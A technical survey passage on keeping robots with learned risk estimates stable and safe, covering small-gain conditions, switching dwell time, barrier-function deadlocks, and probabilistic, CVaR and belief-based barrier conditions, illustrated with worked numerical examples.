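With a total risk of 0.1, a third of it reserved for hopeless scenes, and an initial safe radius of 4 m, CORE guarantees that 90% of trajectories stay safe. In simulated tasks that deliberately steered the robot into forbidden areas, CORE succeeded in 93.3% of runs. A version with fixed rules written in advance succeeded in 16.6%, and a filter that used only geometry prevented none of the violations. On a four-legged Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of runs, but with only 15 such runs, the shortfall from 90% could easily be chance.

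The number depends on m(r), and the evidence for m(r) is thin. Ravichandran and colleagues based it on a test with 100 images from their own experimental scenes, in which the model got 85% of the unsafe rules right. Most of the failures on the real robot happened instead because the system put a correct rule in the wrong place or the segmentation network misidentified an object. The formula also treats successive looks as independent, but a sign that is hard to read now will probably still be hard to read in a few seconds. Ravichandran and colleagues compensate by setting m(r) below the measured value, which is a matter of judgement.

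Time is the tightest constraint, because the vision-language model needs 4.4 seconds to answer and the mapping stage takes another 0.75 seconds on average. The system also discards measurements closer than 3 m, where nearby obstacles block the view, and beyond 7 m, where the depth data are poor. A robot driving towards a wet-floor sign at 0.5 m/s crosses this 4 m band in eight seconds, which is enough time for one complete answer if the stages run one after the other. At 1 m/s, the robot may cross the band before the first answer reaches the map. If something first appears within 3 m, such as a person stepping out of a doorway, the system cannot add a contextual rule for it in time, and the assumption that the boundary does not change suddenly can then fail.

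## When does feeding back a learned risk estimate keep the robot stable?

A robot that respects every safety limit can still be useless if it lurches between full speed and standstill or stops short of its goal. A learned risk estimate can cause this even when it is fairly accurate. The estimate usually rises with the robot's speed, since a faster robot has less time to stop. When the estimate rises, the controller slows the robot, which lowers the estimate, and the controller then speeds the robot up again. Whether these swings die out depends on how strongly the controller and the estimator react to each other.

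### A robot that cannot settle on a speed

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let v be the robot's speed as a fraction of full speed. The network estimates the risk as L × v, and the controller sets the next speed to 1 minus the estimated risk:

v_next = 1 − Lv,

cut off at 0 and 1. The number L is the slope of the estimate, that is, how fast it rises with speed. At the speed 1/(1 + L) the rule returns the same speed again, so the robot could stay there. Each step multiplies any deviation from this balance speed by −L.

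For L = 0.8, the balance speed is 0.56. A robot that starts at full speed then moves at 0.20, 0.84, 0.33, 0.74 and 0.41, and each swing is a fifth smaller than the one before. For L = 1.2, the balance speed is 0.45. A robot that starts close to it, at 0.50, then moves at 0.40, 0.52, 0.38 and 0.55. The swings grow until the robot stops at the thirteenth step, and from then on it alternates between full speed and standstill.

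The steep estimator may be right, because the danger may really rise that fast. An estimate can also stay close to the true risk and still have a much steeper slope. Suppose the true risk is 0.8v and the network adds a ripple of 0.02 sin(50(v − 5/9)). The estimate is never off by more than 0.02, so it would look excellent on a test set. But at the balance speed of 5/9 the ripple has a slope of 1, which raises the slope of the estimate to 1.8. The robot drifts away from the balance speed and ends up alternating between 0.50 and 0.61. These swings persist because the ripple is steep, though its small height limits their size. A designer therefore has to check the estimator's slope as well as its accuracy.

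### Input-to-state stability and the small-gain condition

Eduardo Sontag introduced a definition in the late 1980s that describes this kind of behaviour. Let x be the deviation from the target and w an error that enters at every step, with a size of at most w̄. The system is input-to-state stable if

‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(w̄)

for every start and every such error. The first term fades to zero as the step number k grows. The function γ, called the gain, is increasing with γ(0) = 0. The robot forgets where it started, and what remains is a deviation in keeping with the size of the error. Input-to-state safety is the analogous property for a safe set.

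In the speed example with L below 1, an extra error of at most w̄ in the estimate gives

|deviation after k steps| ≤ L^k × |initial deviation| + w̄/(1 − L).

With an error of 0.05, the robot's speed ends up within 0.10 of the balance speed if L = 0.5, and within 0.25 if L = 0.8. If L = 0.95, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee. A constant error has a much smaller effect. For L = 0.8, it shifts the speed by only 0.05/1.8, or about 0.03. The speed can be off by the full 0.25 only if the error changes sign in step with the robot's swings. Independent sensor noise rarely does this for long, but an error that depends on the speed can do it indefinitely, as the ripple did.

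Real robots take time to change speed, and real estimators have memory, so a single slope no longer describes the loop. The small-gain argument treats the robot and the estimator as two blocks with a gain each. Suppose the robot's deviation eventually stays below g₁ times the largest deviation of the risk signal. Suppose also that the risk signal's deviation eventually stays below g₂ times the robot's largest deviation, plus w̄. If

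g₁g₂ < 1,

a disturbance shrinks on every trip round the loop, and the robot's deviation eventually stays below g₁w̄/(1 − g₁g₂). For gains that are curved functions, the condition becomes g₁(g₂(s)) < s for every s > 0, in a theorem that Zhong-Ping Jiang, Andrew Teel and Laurent Praly proved in 1994.

A controller that responds less strongly to estimated risk can therefore keep the loop stable with a steeper estimator. If the controller subtracts only half the estimated risk, the loop remains stable for slopes up to 2, but the robot still drives at half speed when the estimated risk is 1.

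### Near the target, or exactly at it

The same structure appears in results on learned controllers for much more general systems. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, consider a nonlinear system in discrete time whose full state the controller measures with an error of at most ζ. A learned policy imitates an expert that brings the state to the target exponentially fast. The policy's slope is at most α, and its commands differ from the expert's by at most ε. The state then eventually stays within

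ℓ(αζ + ε)/(1 − q)

of the target, where ℓ measures how strongly a command moves the state and q < 1 is the factor by which the expert's bound on the deviation shrinks per step. The slope multiplies the measurement error, and 1 − q plays the role of 1 − L. The theorem also requires this distance to be no larger than the radius of the region that the demonstrations come from, because outside it nobody knows what the policy does.

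Al Makdah and colleagues were able to limit α during training, and they tested the effect on a simulated vehicle. The expert's slope was 0.51. A policy with α limited to 1 reproduced the expert exactly, but one limited to 0.1 could not, and it followed the reference path less well. Measurement errors of up to 0.5 made the first policy perform worse but hardly affected the second. The bound is hard to evaluate for a designer who has only demonstrations, because q depends on the dynamics and on the cost function that the expert minimises.

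*Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) derives the corresponding result in continuous time from a Lyapunov function. The network approximates an optimal controller's command to within δ. If δ is small enough and the robot starts close enough to the target, the state converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the target whose radius is proportional to δ. For example, a robot might be designed to approach its charging dock at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance in metres, with a command error of up to 0.1 m/s. The paper's formula then gives a radius of 0.1/θ metres for any chosen θ between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.8, the robot comes within 12.5 cm of the dock, at a guaranteed exponential rate of 0.2 per second.

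A sharper analysis could not reduce the radius to zero. If a constant error pushes the robot away from the dock at 0.1 m/s, the robot stops 10 cm short, where the error cancels the correction. The system converges to the exact target only if the error vanishes there and grows slowly enough nearby. For the dock, an error of at most c times the distance does not prevent convergence if c is below 1 per second. The ripple in the speed example vanished at the balance speed, but its slope of 1 exceeded the margin of 0.2 left by an estimator with L = 0.8.

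Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues remove the error at the target by subtracting the network's output there from its output everywhere, then adding a classical linear controller that is optimal close to the target. This makes the target an exact equilibrium whatever the network's weights, but not necessarily a stable one. They compared designs on an unstable equation of the kind used in fluid dynamics, with 64 state variables and two inputs, and simulated 100 trajectories for each controller. Some ordinary networks failed to stabilise the system despite very high accuracy on test data. One followed the optimal path closely for about 15 time units and then diverged. All the networks with the new design stabilised it, including inaccurate ones.

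The construction is easy to copy for a fixed charging dock, where an engineer can record the estimator's bias once and subtract it. For a robot that drives among people, the balance speed changes with every scene, so correcting the bias at one speed does not remove the error in every scene.

### Errors without an upper limit

For Gaussian noise w̄ is infinite, and input-to-state stability promises nothing. Chapman and Kalogerias (2022), in *Risk-Aware Stability of Discrete-Time Systems*, bound a statistic of the state's energy instead, where energy means a squared measure of the deviation. They call a system stable with respect to a risk measure ρ if

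ρ(energy at step t) ≤ aλᵗ × (initial energy) + b,

with λ below 1. When b depends on the noise, this is a form of noise-to-state stability. Miroslav Krstić, Hua Deng and colleagues had developed that notion from the late 1990s, and it usually concerns averages or probabilities. Chapman and Kalogerias also allow tail risks, such as the average over the worst 5% of cases.

Their main theorem covers stable linear systems x_(t+1) = Ax_t + w_t, with noise that is independent of the state and from step to step. For a broad class of risk measures, b is then a constant times the same risk measure applied to the energy of the noise. They also prove that an offset b for the mean implies an offset of at most b/α for the average over the worst share α, or 20b for the worst 5%. In the speed example with L = 0.8 and independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.05, the standard deviation of the speed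 settles at 0.083. The worst 5% of squared deviations then average about 5.6 times the mean, well below the bound of 20 times.

Chapman and Kalogerias compared a controller that minimises only the expected energy one step ahead with one that also penalises the variance of that energy. The second controller uses a higher gain and adds a constant command that counteracts the skewness of the noise. It reduced the bias term in their bound by up to 40%, and also reduced the extreme peaks in the simulated energy. These results come from one simulated system with two state variables, in which 30% of the disturbances were large shocks.

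"Risk" in this work is a statistic of how far the state strays, and no network estimates it. The independence assumption also makes the theorem hard to apply to a learned estimator. The ripple's error depends entirely on the robot's speed, as do many errors from a camera that blurs when the robot drives fast.

### A learned state that omits the unstable part

Many robots feed a short list of numbers, called the latent state, back to the controller instead of a single number. An encoder network compresses the sensor data into the latent state, and a second, small model predicts how the latent state will change. An engineer can then design a controller for the small model and run it on the real robot. Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, ask how accurate the encoder and the small model must be for this controller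 to stabilise the robot.

Their result covers linear systems x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t whose full state the encoder receives. The encoder is linear, z = Ex, and so is the latent model, z_(t+1) = Lz_t + Hu_t, where L is now a matrix. The guarantee requires three quantities to be small. The first measures how much of the system's unstable motion the encoder leaves out. The second, ‖EA − LE‖, measures how far the latent model's evolution departs from that of the encoded state, and the third, ‖EB − H‖, measures the same mismatch for the effect of commands. If the largest of these is below a threshold, a controller that minimises the latent model's worst-case amplification of disturbances also stabilises the real system. The threshold depends on A and B, so someone with only data cannot directly check whether a trained model meets it.

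Lutkus and colleagues also show that training can miss the unstable motion without the loss revealing it. A common training objective measures only how well the latent model predicts future latent states. A model can do this perfectly even if the encoder ignores an unstable direction, because the model then never has to predict motion in that direction. Predicting latent states further ahead does not fix this, but adding a decoder that reconstructs the full state does, provided that the model has to reconstruct states many steps ahead. Over a single step, omitting an unstable motion adds little more error than omitting a harmless one, but over many steps the unstable motion dominates the error.

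The experiments testing this used a simulated flexible arm with 20 sections and 40 state variables, which can fall over through one bending motion. Near the upright position, this motion grows by a factor of 1.129 every 0.05 seconds, so it doubles in about 0.3 seconds. On the linearised arm, training with reconstruction gave a stabilising controller in none of 40 runs at horizons of up to 10 steps, and in 39 of 40 at a horizon of 40 steps. Training on latent prediction alone almost always failed, except with one method of keeping the encoder from collapsing, which worked in all eight of its runs at horizons from 2 to 20 steps. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that bad solutions exist but not that training always finds them. On the full nonlinear arm, the controller trained with reconstruction returned the arm to upright from bends of up to 122°, while under the controller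 trained on latent prediction the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. The theorem does not cover this nonlinear case, and the latent state in these experiments was not an estimate of danger.

### Delay and smoothing

Smoothing a fluctuating risk estimate can stabilize the robot. If the controller in the speed example uses a running average that gives weight a to the newest estimate and 1 − a to the previous average, each step multiplies a deviation by 1 − a(1 + L) instead of −L. With L = 1.2 and a = 0.5, this factor is −0.1, so the robot settles almost at once instead of alternating between full speed and standstill.

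Delay reduces this benefit. The table gives the largest slope L at which the robot still settles when the network's estimate is based on the current speed, or on the speed one or two steps earlier.

| Weight of the newest estimate | No delay | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 5 | 3.4 |

As the delay grows, the limit on the loop gain falls back towards 1 for any amount of smoothing. If the gain is below 1, the robot settles however long the delay is, because neither delaying nor averaging a signal makes it larger, so the small-gain condition still holds. This condition is useful for a slow estimator, such as a vision-language model whose response time varies, but it is too strict for a fast one because it would reject most of the stable cases in the table.

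Smoothing also delays the response to real danger. If a child runs into the robot's path and the raw estimate jumps from 0 to 1, the average with a = 0.2 takes 11 steps to pass 0.9, which is more than a second at ten steps per second. A designer can let increases through immediately and smooth only the decreases, so that the robot still brakes at once. With no delay in the feedback loop, this lowers the limit on L from 3 to 2 for a = 0.5, and from 9 to 5 for a = 0.2, the same limits as for a symmetric average that is one step late.

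### Switching at a threshold

Many controllers use a risk estimate only to choose between modes. For example, a robot might drive at full speed while the estimated risk is below 0.5 and at a fifth of full speed otherwise, again with a risk of 0.8v. At full speed the estimate is 0.8, so the robot slows down. This lowers the estimate to 0.16, so the robot speeds up again. Engineers call this switching between modes at every step chattering.

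The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for slowing down and speeding up. With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3, this robot still chatters, because the change of speed alone moves the estimate by 0.64, more than the gap of 0.4. The gap has to exceed the change caused by switching speed plus the noise. Alternatively, the network can estimate the risk at a fixed reference speed, so that slowing down no longer lowers the estimate.

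Switching between controllers can also make a robot unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. Suppose a robot has a sideways offset p from its path and a heading error q, in suitable units. At each step, controller A turns (p, q) into (2q, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2p). Either controller alone brings any deviation to zero in two steps. But if the robot starts at (1, 0) and alternates between them, starting with B, it goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). Each controller replaces one kind of error with a larger error of the other kind, and the robot switches just before the same controller would have removed the new error.

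The robot would be fine if it kept each controller for at least two steps. João Hespanha and Stephen Morse showed in 1999 that it is enough to limit how often the system switches on average. Give each mode its own Lyapunov function, and let each function decrease at a rate of at least λ while its mode is active. Let μ be the largest factor by which one function can exceed another at the same state. After N switches in time t, the current function is at most

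μᴺe^(−λt)

times its initial value. This tends to zero if the average time between switches, the average dwell time, is longer than ln μ/λ. With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, that is 2.8 seconds. Occasional bursts of switching do no lasting harm as long as the long-run average holds.

A robot that has just detected a person can't wait 2.8 seconds before it slows down. But the theorem sets a minimum only for the average time between switches, so the designer can let the robot enter the cautious mode immediately and delay only the exit. If the robot stays cautious for more than 5.5 seconds each time it enters that mode, it makes at most two switches per 5.5 seconds apart from the initial burst, and the average is long enough. The calculation assumes that both modes lead to the same goal. If the cautious mode is a full stop, its Lyapunov function stays constant while the robot waits, so only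 the time in motion counts towards λt. The same is true when a runtime monitor switches the robot to a fallback controller.

### When the safety constraint blocks the goal

In the joint quadratic program from the first section, the penalised slack δ can make up for any shortfall in the required decrease of the Lyapunov function V, so the program allows the robot to stop making progress.

Suppose the goal is at the origin and a person stands 2 m in front of it, directly on the robot's path. The robot must stay at least 0.5 m from the person, so it meets the boundary 2.5 m from the goal. Any forward motion there would violate the barrier condition, and a small sideways step does not reduce V to first order. The optimal solution is therefore to stand still, with δ equal to the entire required decrease in V. Raising the penalty on δ does not change this solution, because no safe command could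 make δ smaller.

Whether the robot can leave this point depends on how strongly its controller corrects sideways errors. Suppose the nominal forward speed is 0.4 times the remaining distance, or 1 m/s at the boundary, and the sideways correction is k times as strong per metre. If the robot is a small distance y off the line, the round boundary deflects its forward motion outwards at a speed of 2y, while the correction pulls it back at 0.4ky. For k below 5, the robot slides round the person and gets stuck only if it arrives exactly on the line. For k above 5, the correction is stronger than the deflection, and the robot returns to the same spot from every nearby position. The second case is not unusual, because path-following controllers often correct sideways errors strongly.

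The learned estimate can create such a trap. If a hazard score raises the required distance from 0.5 m to 1.5 m, the boundary becomes flatter and the critical value of k drops from 5 to 2.3. A robot with k = 3 therefore gets past the person with the newspaper but gets stuck in front of the person with the soup.

Matheus Reis, Pedro Aguiar and Paulo Tabuada proved in 2021 that these programs can create stable unwanted equilibria even for a linear system with a single convex obstacle. They extended the program to avoid equilibria on the boundary. Xiao Tan and Dimos Dimarogonas proposed a simpler modification that removes the unwanted equilibria inside the safe set and one type on its boundary, but other boundary equilibria can remain.

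No continuous rule that depends only on the robot's position can bring the robot to the goal from every start when there is an obstacle to drive around. From some starts the robot passes the obstacle on the left and from others on the right, but from somewhere in between it does neither and gets stuck at a balance point. Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon showed in 1990 that round obstacles create at least one balance point each. A continuous controller can at best make these points unstable, so that the robot avoids them from almost every start.

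A controller that commits to one side escapes this limit because it has memory, but that makes it a switched controller, so it again needs hysteresis or a dwell time. Without them, the robot can dither in front of the person if a noisy risk estimate keeps changing which side looks safer. A random sideways nudge frees a stuck robot when k is below the critical value, because any small offset then grows by itself. Above that value, the correction cancels a small nudge within seconds, so the robot has to move its intermediate goal to one side of the person until it has passed them.

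## What can be promised when risk is a probability?

When errors have no upper limit, a designer can still require that the probability of failure be small. But even a risk much smaller than the first section's 1% per step adds up quickly over a trip. Suppose a robot takes 50 steps a second and has a 0.1% chance of violating its safety limit at each step. If the violations are independent, the chance of at least one in a minute, or 3,000 steps, is 1 − 0.999^3000, which is about 95%.

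### From steps to missions

A perception network's errors are rarely independent, because consecutive images are almost the same. If violations come in one-second stretches, there are only 60 independent chances per minute for one to begin, and the probability of at least one falls to 5.8%. The robot is not obviously safer, because it still spends an average of 3 of the 3,000 steps in violation, now concentrated in whole seconds that occur in about one minute out of 17.

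Correlation can also raise the risk over a whole run. If no run can contain more than one violation, a risk of 0.1% per step adds up to certainty after 1,000 steps. A designer who knows nothing about the correlation can still add up the risks of all the steps to get an upper bound. To keep the risk per minute below 1% this way, the risk per step must be at most 0.000333%. Assuming independence would raise this limit only to 0.000335%, so the assumption makes almost no difference when risks are small.

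Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, build a barrier condition from the risk per step. Time now runs in steps, and the condition is

P(h(x_(k+1)) ≥ αh(x_k)) ≥ 1 − δ.

In this section, α is the share of h, between 0 and 1, that the robot must keep from one step to the next. If every safe state has a command that achieves this and the controller always chooses such a command, the robot stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. The proof multiplies the probabilities of staying safe at each step, given safety so far. It assumes that disturbances are drawn independently from the same distribution.

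The condition "in every safe state" matters for a learned estimator because its failure rate in some states can be far higher than its average. A network may fail on 0.1% of test images because it fails on 10% of the backlit ones. In a backlit corridor, the robot then faces a 10% chance of estimator failure at every step.

Since the full distribution is usually unknown, Mestres and colleagues derive four stricter conditions that need less information. One uses the mean and an upper limit on h, and another uses the mean and the variance. The other two use recorded disturbances, so they hold only at a stated confidence level. They tested all four on a simulated four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with δ = 10% and 20 steps. With these values, the theorem guarantees only a 12% chance that a run stays safe. In 400 runs per method, far fewer than the permitted 88% failed.

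The conditions differ most in how much noise they tolerate before no command satisfies them. With sideways noise of standard deviation 0.03 m per step, the condition based on the mean alone already had no solution. The condition based on mean and variance failed at 0.16 m. The most tolerant condition, which checks each command against 113 recorded disturbances, failed at 0.21 m. On a real robot crossing a slanted, slippery ramp, a filter built from 5,000 recorded steps succeeded in four of five runs, though five runs are too few to check a probability. With a filter that ignored the disturbance, the robot consistently left the safe set. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds a similar filter from barrier functions made of flat pieces, which can represent complicated safe sets while keeping the computation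 manageable.

### A barrier condition on the average

Another approach bounds the risk of the whole mission directly. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, require the barrier condition to hold only on average:

E[h(x_(k+1)) | x_k] ≥ αh(x_k).

The left side is the expected value of h at the next step, given the current state. Suppose that h never exceeds a maximum M. If h is a distance, which has no maximum, the designer can cap it at 2 m, say. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a short proof of the resulting bound. For a mission of K steps, define

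W_k = Mα^(−K) − α^(−k)h(x_k).

W is never negative during the mission, because h is at most M and α^(−k) is at most α^(−K). It is also never expected to grow, since the barrier condition makes the expected value of α^(−(k+1))h(x_(k+1)) at least α^(−k)h(x_k). Mathematicians call such a quantity a nonnegative supermartingale. W starts at Mα^(−K) − h(x₀), and if h becomes negative, W exceeds Mα^(−K). Ville's inequality, which the CORE system also relies on, limits the probability of this to the starting value divided by that level:

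P(exit within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h(x₀)/M)α^K.

The full theorem of 2023 also covers a tolerated violation e ≥ 0 and a condition with a constant shift s, E[h(x_(k+1)) | x_k] ≥ αh(x_k) + s. For s between −e(1 − α) and M(1 − α), it states that

P(h < −e within K steps) ≤ 1 − [(h(x₀) + e)/(M + e)] · [(Mα + e + s)/(M + e)]^K.

A second, similar formula covers smaller values of s. The theorem requires a continuous h, a known starting state, independent disturbances from one fixed distribution, and a condition that holds at every state, including unsafe ones. Only violations at the sampling instants count. The controller must also know the current state, though *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) combines the approach with a state estimator.

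A guarantee about the probability of staying safe has to cover a finite number of steps. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames give the example of a robot whose next position is its command plus standard Gaussian noise, and which has to stay within 1 of the origin. Even with the best command, which is always zero, the robot has a more than 30% chance of failing at every step, so it will almost surely fail eventually.

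The simple formula gives these bounds for 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 Hz:

| Share of h the robot must keep per step | Start at h = M | Start at h = M/2 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.999 | 9.5% | 55% |
| α = 0.98 | 87% | 93% |

The second row corresponds to the robot and the person from the earlier examples, with a decay rate of 1 per second. Its bound, that at most 87% of runs fail, guarantees very little. The bound in the first row is useful, at least for a robot that starts at the maximum of h. But with α = 0.999 the filter lets the robot approach at only 5 cm/s from 1.5 m away, and over a minute the bound rises to 95% even then.

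This bound is the best possible under the same assumptions. If the noise at each step either returns h to M or pushes it just below zero, with probabilities that exactly satisfy the condition on the mean, the robot fails with the probability in the formula. A better bound requires assumptions that exclude this kind of noise.

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames assume two extra limits: in a single step h never falls more than a fixed amount below its expected value, and its variance stays below σ². Their bound, which comes from an inequality by David Freedman, no longer requires a maximum for h and can be much tighter. With h(x₀) = M = 1 m, noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, and drops of at most 5 cm, the bound over 100 steps falls from 9.5% to about three in a billion for α = 0.999. For α = 0.98 it falls from 87% to 48%, or to 12% in a sharper version that accounts for early disturbances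 fading. However, Gaussian noise violates the limit on single drops, and so does a perception network that occasionally loses track of a person. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) looks for more flexible bounds with affine and quadratic barrier functions.

### The Jensen correction

To enforce the condition on the mean, the filter needs the expected value of h at the next step, which differs from the value of h at the expected next position. In the corridor example, h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line in metres. If the robot's expected next position is on the centre line, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, h at the expected position is 0.25. The expected value of h is 0.25 − 0.2² = 0.21, because deviations to either side lower h.

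Jensen's inequality says that this error always has the same sign: for a concave h, one that curves downwards like this one, the shortcut never underestimates safety. Cosner and colleagues subtract a correction of

½λ_max × (sum of the variances of the state variables),

where λ_max is the largest curvature of h. In the corridor λ_max is 2 and the correction is 0.04, exactly the difference above. For other concave functions it may be larger than necessary. In the straight approach to a person, h is linear in the distance and needs no correction.

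The correction requires the mean and variance of the disturbance, which a network can learn. In *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues train a generative network on the differences between a drone's predicted and actual motion, and use the mean and covariance it gives for the current state in the corrected condition. The drone left the safe set in 11% of 100 simulated two-second flights towards the ground, against a theoretical bound of 82%. It did so in 56% of flights with a filter that had no disturbance model, and in 32% with the true mean and covariance in place of the learned ones. The learned values can't be more accurate than the true ones, so the network probably overestimated the noise and made the drone more cautious, but an underestimate would have looked just as plausible before the flight.

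### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The mean loss can look harmless even when a rare outcome is very bad. In the running example, let w be the speed at which the person walks towards the robot over the next step. Suppose w is 0 m/s with a probability of 80%, 0.4 m/s with 15%, 1 m/s with 4% and 2 m/s with 1%. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the barrier condition is v + w ≤ h, so w is the loss the robot has to allow for.

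The value at risk (VaR) at level 5% is the smallest loss that at most 5% of cases exceed. Here it is 0.4 m/s, since w is higher in exactly 5% of cases. The tail risk from the earlier sections, the average over the worst 5% of cases, is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Here it is

(4% × 1 + 1% × 2)/5% = 1.2 m/s.

If the robot is 2 m from the person, h is 1.5, and each way of allowing for w gives a different speed limit:

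| Condition | Allowance for w | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 m/s | 1.38 m/s |
| VaR, worst 5% | 0.4 m/s | 1.1 m/s |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Worst case | 2 m/s | −0.5 m/s |

The mean condition lets the robot drive almost as if the person stood still, and a single step has a 20% probability of violating v + w ≤ h. The VaR condition limits this probability to 5% but does not account for how bad the remaining cases are. If the fastest people ran at 4 m/s instead of 2 m/s, the VaR would not change, but the CVaR would rise to 1.6 m/s. The CVaR is never below the VaR, so a robot that satisfies the CVaR condition also has at most a 5% probability of a violation.

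This sensitivity to rare cases is also a weakness when a network supplies the distribution. Suppose the designer sets the level at 1%, where the true CVaR is 2 m/s and the robot has to back away. If the network assigns the two fastest speeds only a tenth of their real probability and the rest to people standing still, the estimated CVaR is 0.8 m/s, and the filter allows a speed of 0.7 m/s. The real chance of violating the condition is then 5%, five times the stated limit. Such an error is easy to make, because there is a 37% chance that 100 independent recorded encounters include nobody walking at 2 m/s. Steps within an encounter are not independent, since a person who has begun to run will probably still be running at the next step.

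### Letting a policy choose the risk level

If the risk level is fixed, a strict setting can leave a robot in a dense crowd without any admissible command, and a loose one exposes it to needless risk in an empty hall. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a policy that chooses a risk level and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. A quadratic program then enforces the CVaR conditions. The policy learns through the program because the software can calculate how changing the risk level would change the final command.

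The proof assumes that each obstacle's motion follows a Gaussian mixture, for example one bell curve for walking on and one each for swerving left and right. For a single Gaussian, the CVaR has a closed form: the mean margin minus a multiple of its standard deviation, 2.06 for the worst 5%. The program requires a CVaR of at least zero for every component of the mixture. If the risk levels of all obstacles add up to at most β at each step, the robot stays safe for K steps with a probability of at least (1 − β)^K. The proof also assumes that a condition that holds at the start of a step holds until the next. The guarantee holds even if the policy is badly trained, because the policy can distribute the budget β but not exceed it, and the extra distances it sets can only make the conditions stricter.

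In simulations with 20 moving obstacles, a robot using the new method reached its goal in 97.0% of 500 runs and collided in 2.6%. A CVaR filter with a fixed risk level reached the goal in 54.6%, and the best competing method, which learns through a barrier filter that ignores uncertainty, reached it in 83.2%. With 30 obstacles, more than in training, the new method's success rate was 88.2%. Adapting the extra distance seems to matter more than adapting the risk level. The robot succeeded in 84.8% of runs with both fixed, 85.4% when only the risk level adapted, and 92.0% when only the distance adapted. The difference between the first two rates is well within chance.

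The theorem does not explain these results. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.5, and a seven-second run has 70 steps, so the guaranteed probability is 0.5^70, which is almost zero. The robot does much better because violating the barrier condition for a tenth of a second usually just brings it closer to an obstacle without causing a collision. The implementation also adds slack when no command satisfies all the conditions, and it applies the conditions only to the three nearest obstacles. The simulator gave the controller the true parameters of the mixture, so the experiments don't show what happens when a network has to estimate them.

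### Barrier functions on a belief

The robot may be unsure where the obstacles are now, as well as where they will go. A particle filter represents this uncertainty, called the belief, with many weighted guesses, or particles. A belief barrier function treats all the particles together as the state of the system. In *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023), the controller keeps the list of all particle positions in a safe set chosen to limit the risk for the real, unknown state. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) applies belief barrier functions to changing surroundings.

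These methods need to know how many objects there are. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, drop this requirement. In their filter, the total weight Λ of the particles in a region is the expected number of objects there. They assume that the objects are independent and that their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the region is empty with probability e^(−Λ). To keep the risk of a violation at or below τ, the controller limits the expected number of objects in the unsafe region to

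Λ ≤ ln(1/(1 − τ)).

For τ = 5%, the limit is 0.0513 objects. If 3,000 particles represent four objects, at most 38 particles may lie in the unsafe region.

The guarantee depends little on the Poisson assumption. For any distribution, the probability of at least one object is at most the expected number of objects, so dropping the assumption would weaken the guarantee only from 5% to 5.13%. The guarantee does need the expected number to be correct, which requires the filter's belief to be correct.

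Han and colleagues prove that a controller that satisfies their conditions keeps the belief in the safe set between sensor readings. Each reading can change the belief abruptly, so they plan for a stricter risk level than the real limit and keep the difference as a reserve. If the controller plans for 1% and the real limit is 5%, a reading may add up to 0.04 expected objects to the unsafe region, but a person who steps out from behind a pillar adds about one. The controller also doesn't ensure that the robot restores the reserve before the next reading, and τ limits the risk at each moment, not over a whole mission.

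In one set of simulations, a robot had to keep four moving objects in its camera's view. It lost sight of an object in 0 of 100 runs at a planned risk of 1%, and in 5 runs at 20%. A filter that reduced each cluster of particles to its average lost one in 49 runs, which shows how much information is lost by keeping only a single best guess. In three obstacle-avoidance tests at a risk level of 5%, the robot collided in 1%, 0% and 0% of runs, against 19%, 24% and 64% for an ordinary barrier filter. That filter ignored the obstacles' velocities, so the difference probably comes more from predicting motion than from handling risk. Raising the risk level to 15% hardly changed the results. An underwater robot with sonar also avoided a moving obstacle in a test tank, though it got its own position from an external camera system.

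### A distribution nobody has verified

All these promises depend on the disturbances, the obstacles or the belief following the assumed distribution. For a network that predicts how people walk, usually nobody has checked this, least of all for the rare cases that determine the risk. A critic can fairly say that "safe with 99% probability" then describes the model, and that a wrong model produces an equally precise number. Han and colleagues leave the mismatch between the belief and reality to future work. Cosner uses generative models to learn the disturbances of several real robots, including a humanoid, but this does not verify that the learned distributions are correct.

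Distributionally robust methods require the condition to hold for every distribution in a specified set. The set may contain all distributions with a given mean and variance, in which case Cantelli's inequality gives the margin. Mestres and colleagues use this inequality in one of their four conditions. The table compares the resulting margins with those for a known Gaussian distribution, in standard deviations.

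| Permitted risk per step | Gaussian, VaR | Gaussian, CVaR | Any distribution with this mean and variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 31.6 |

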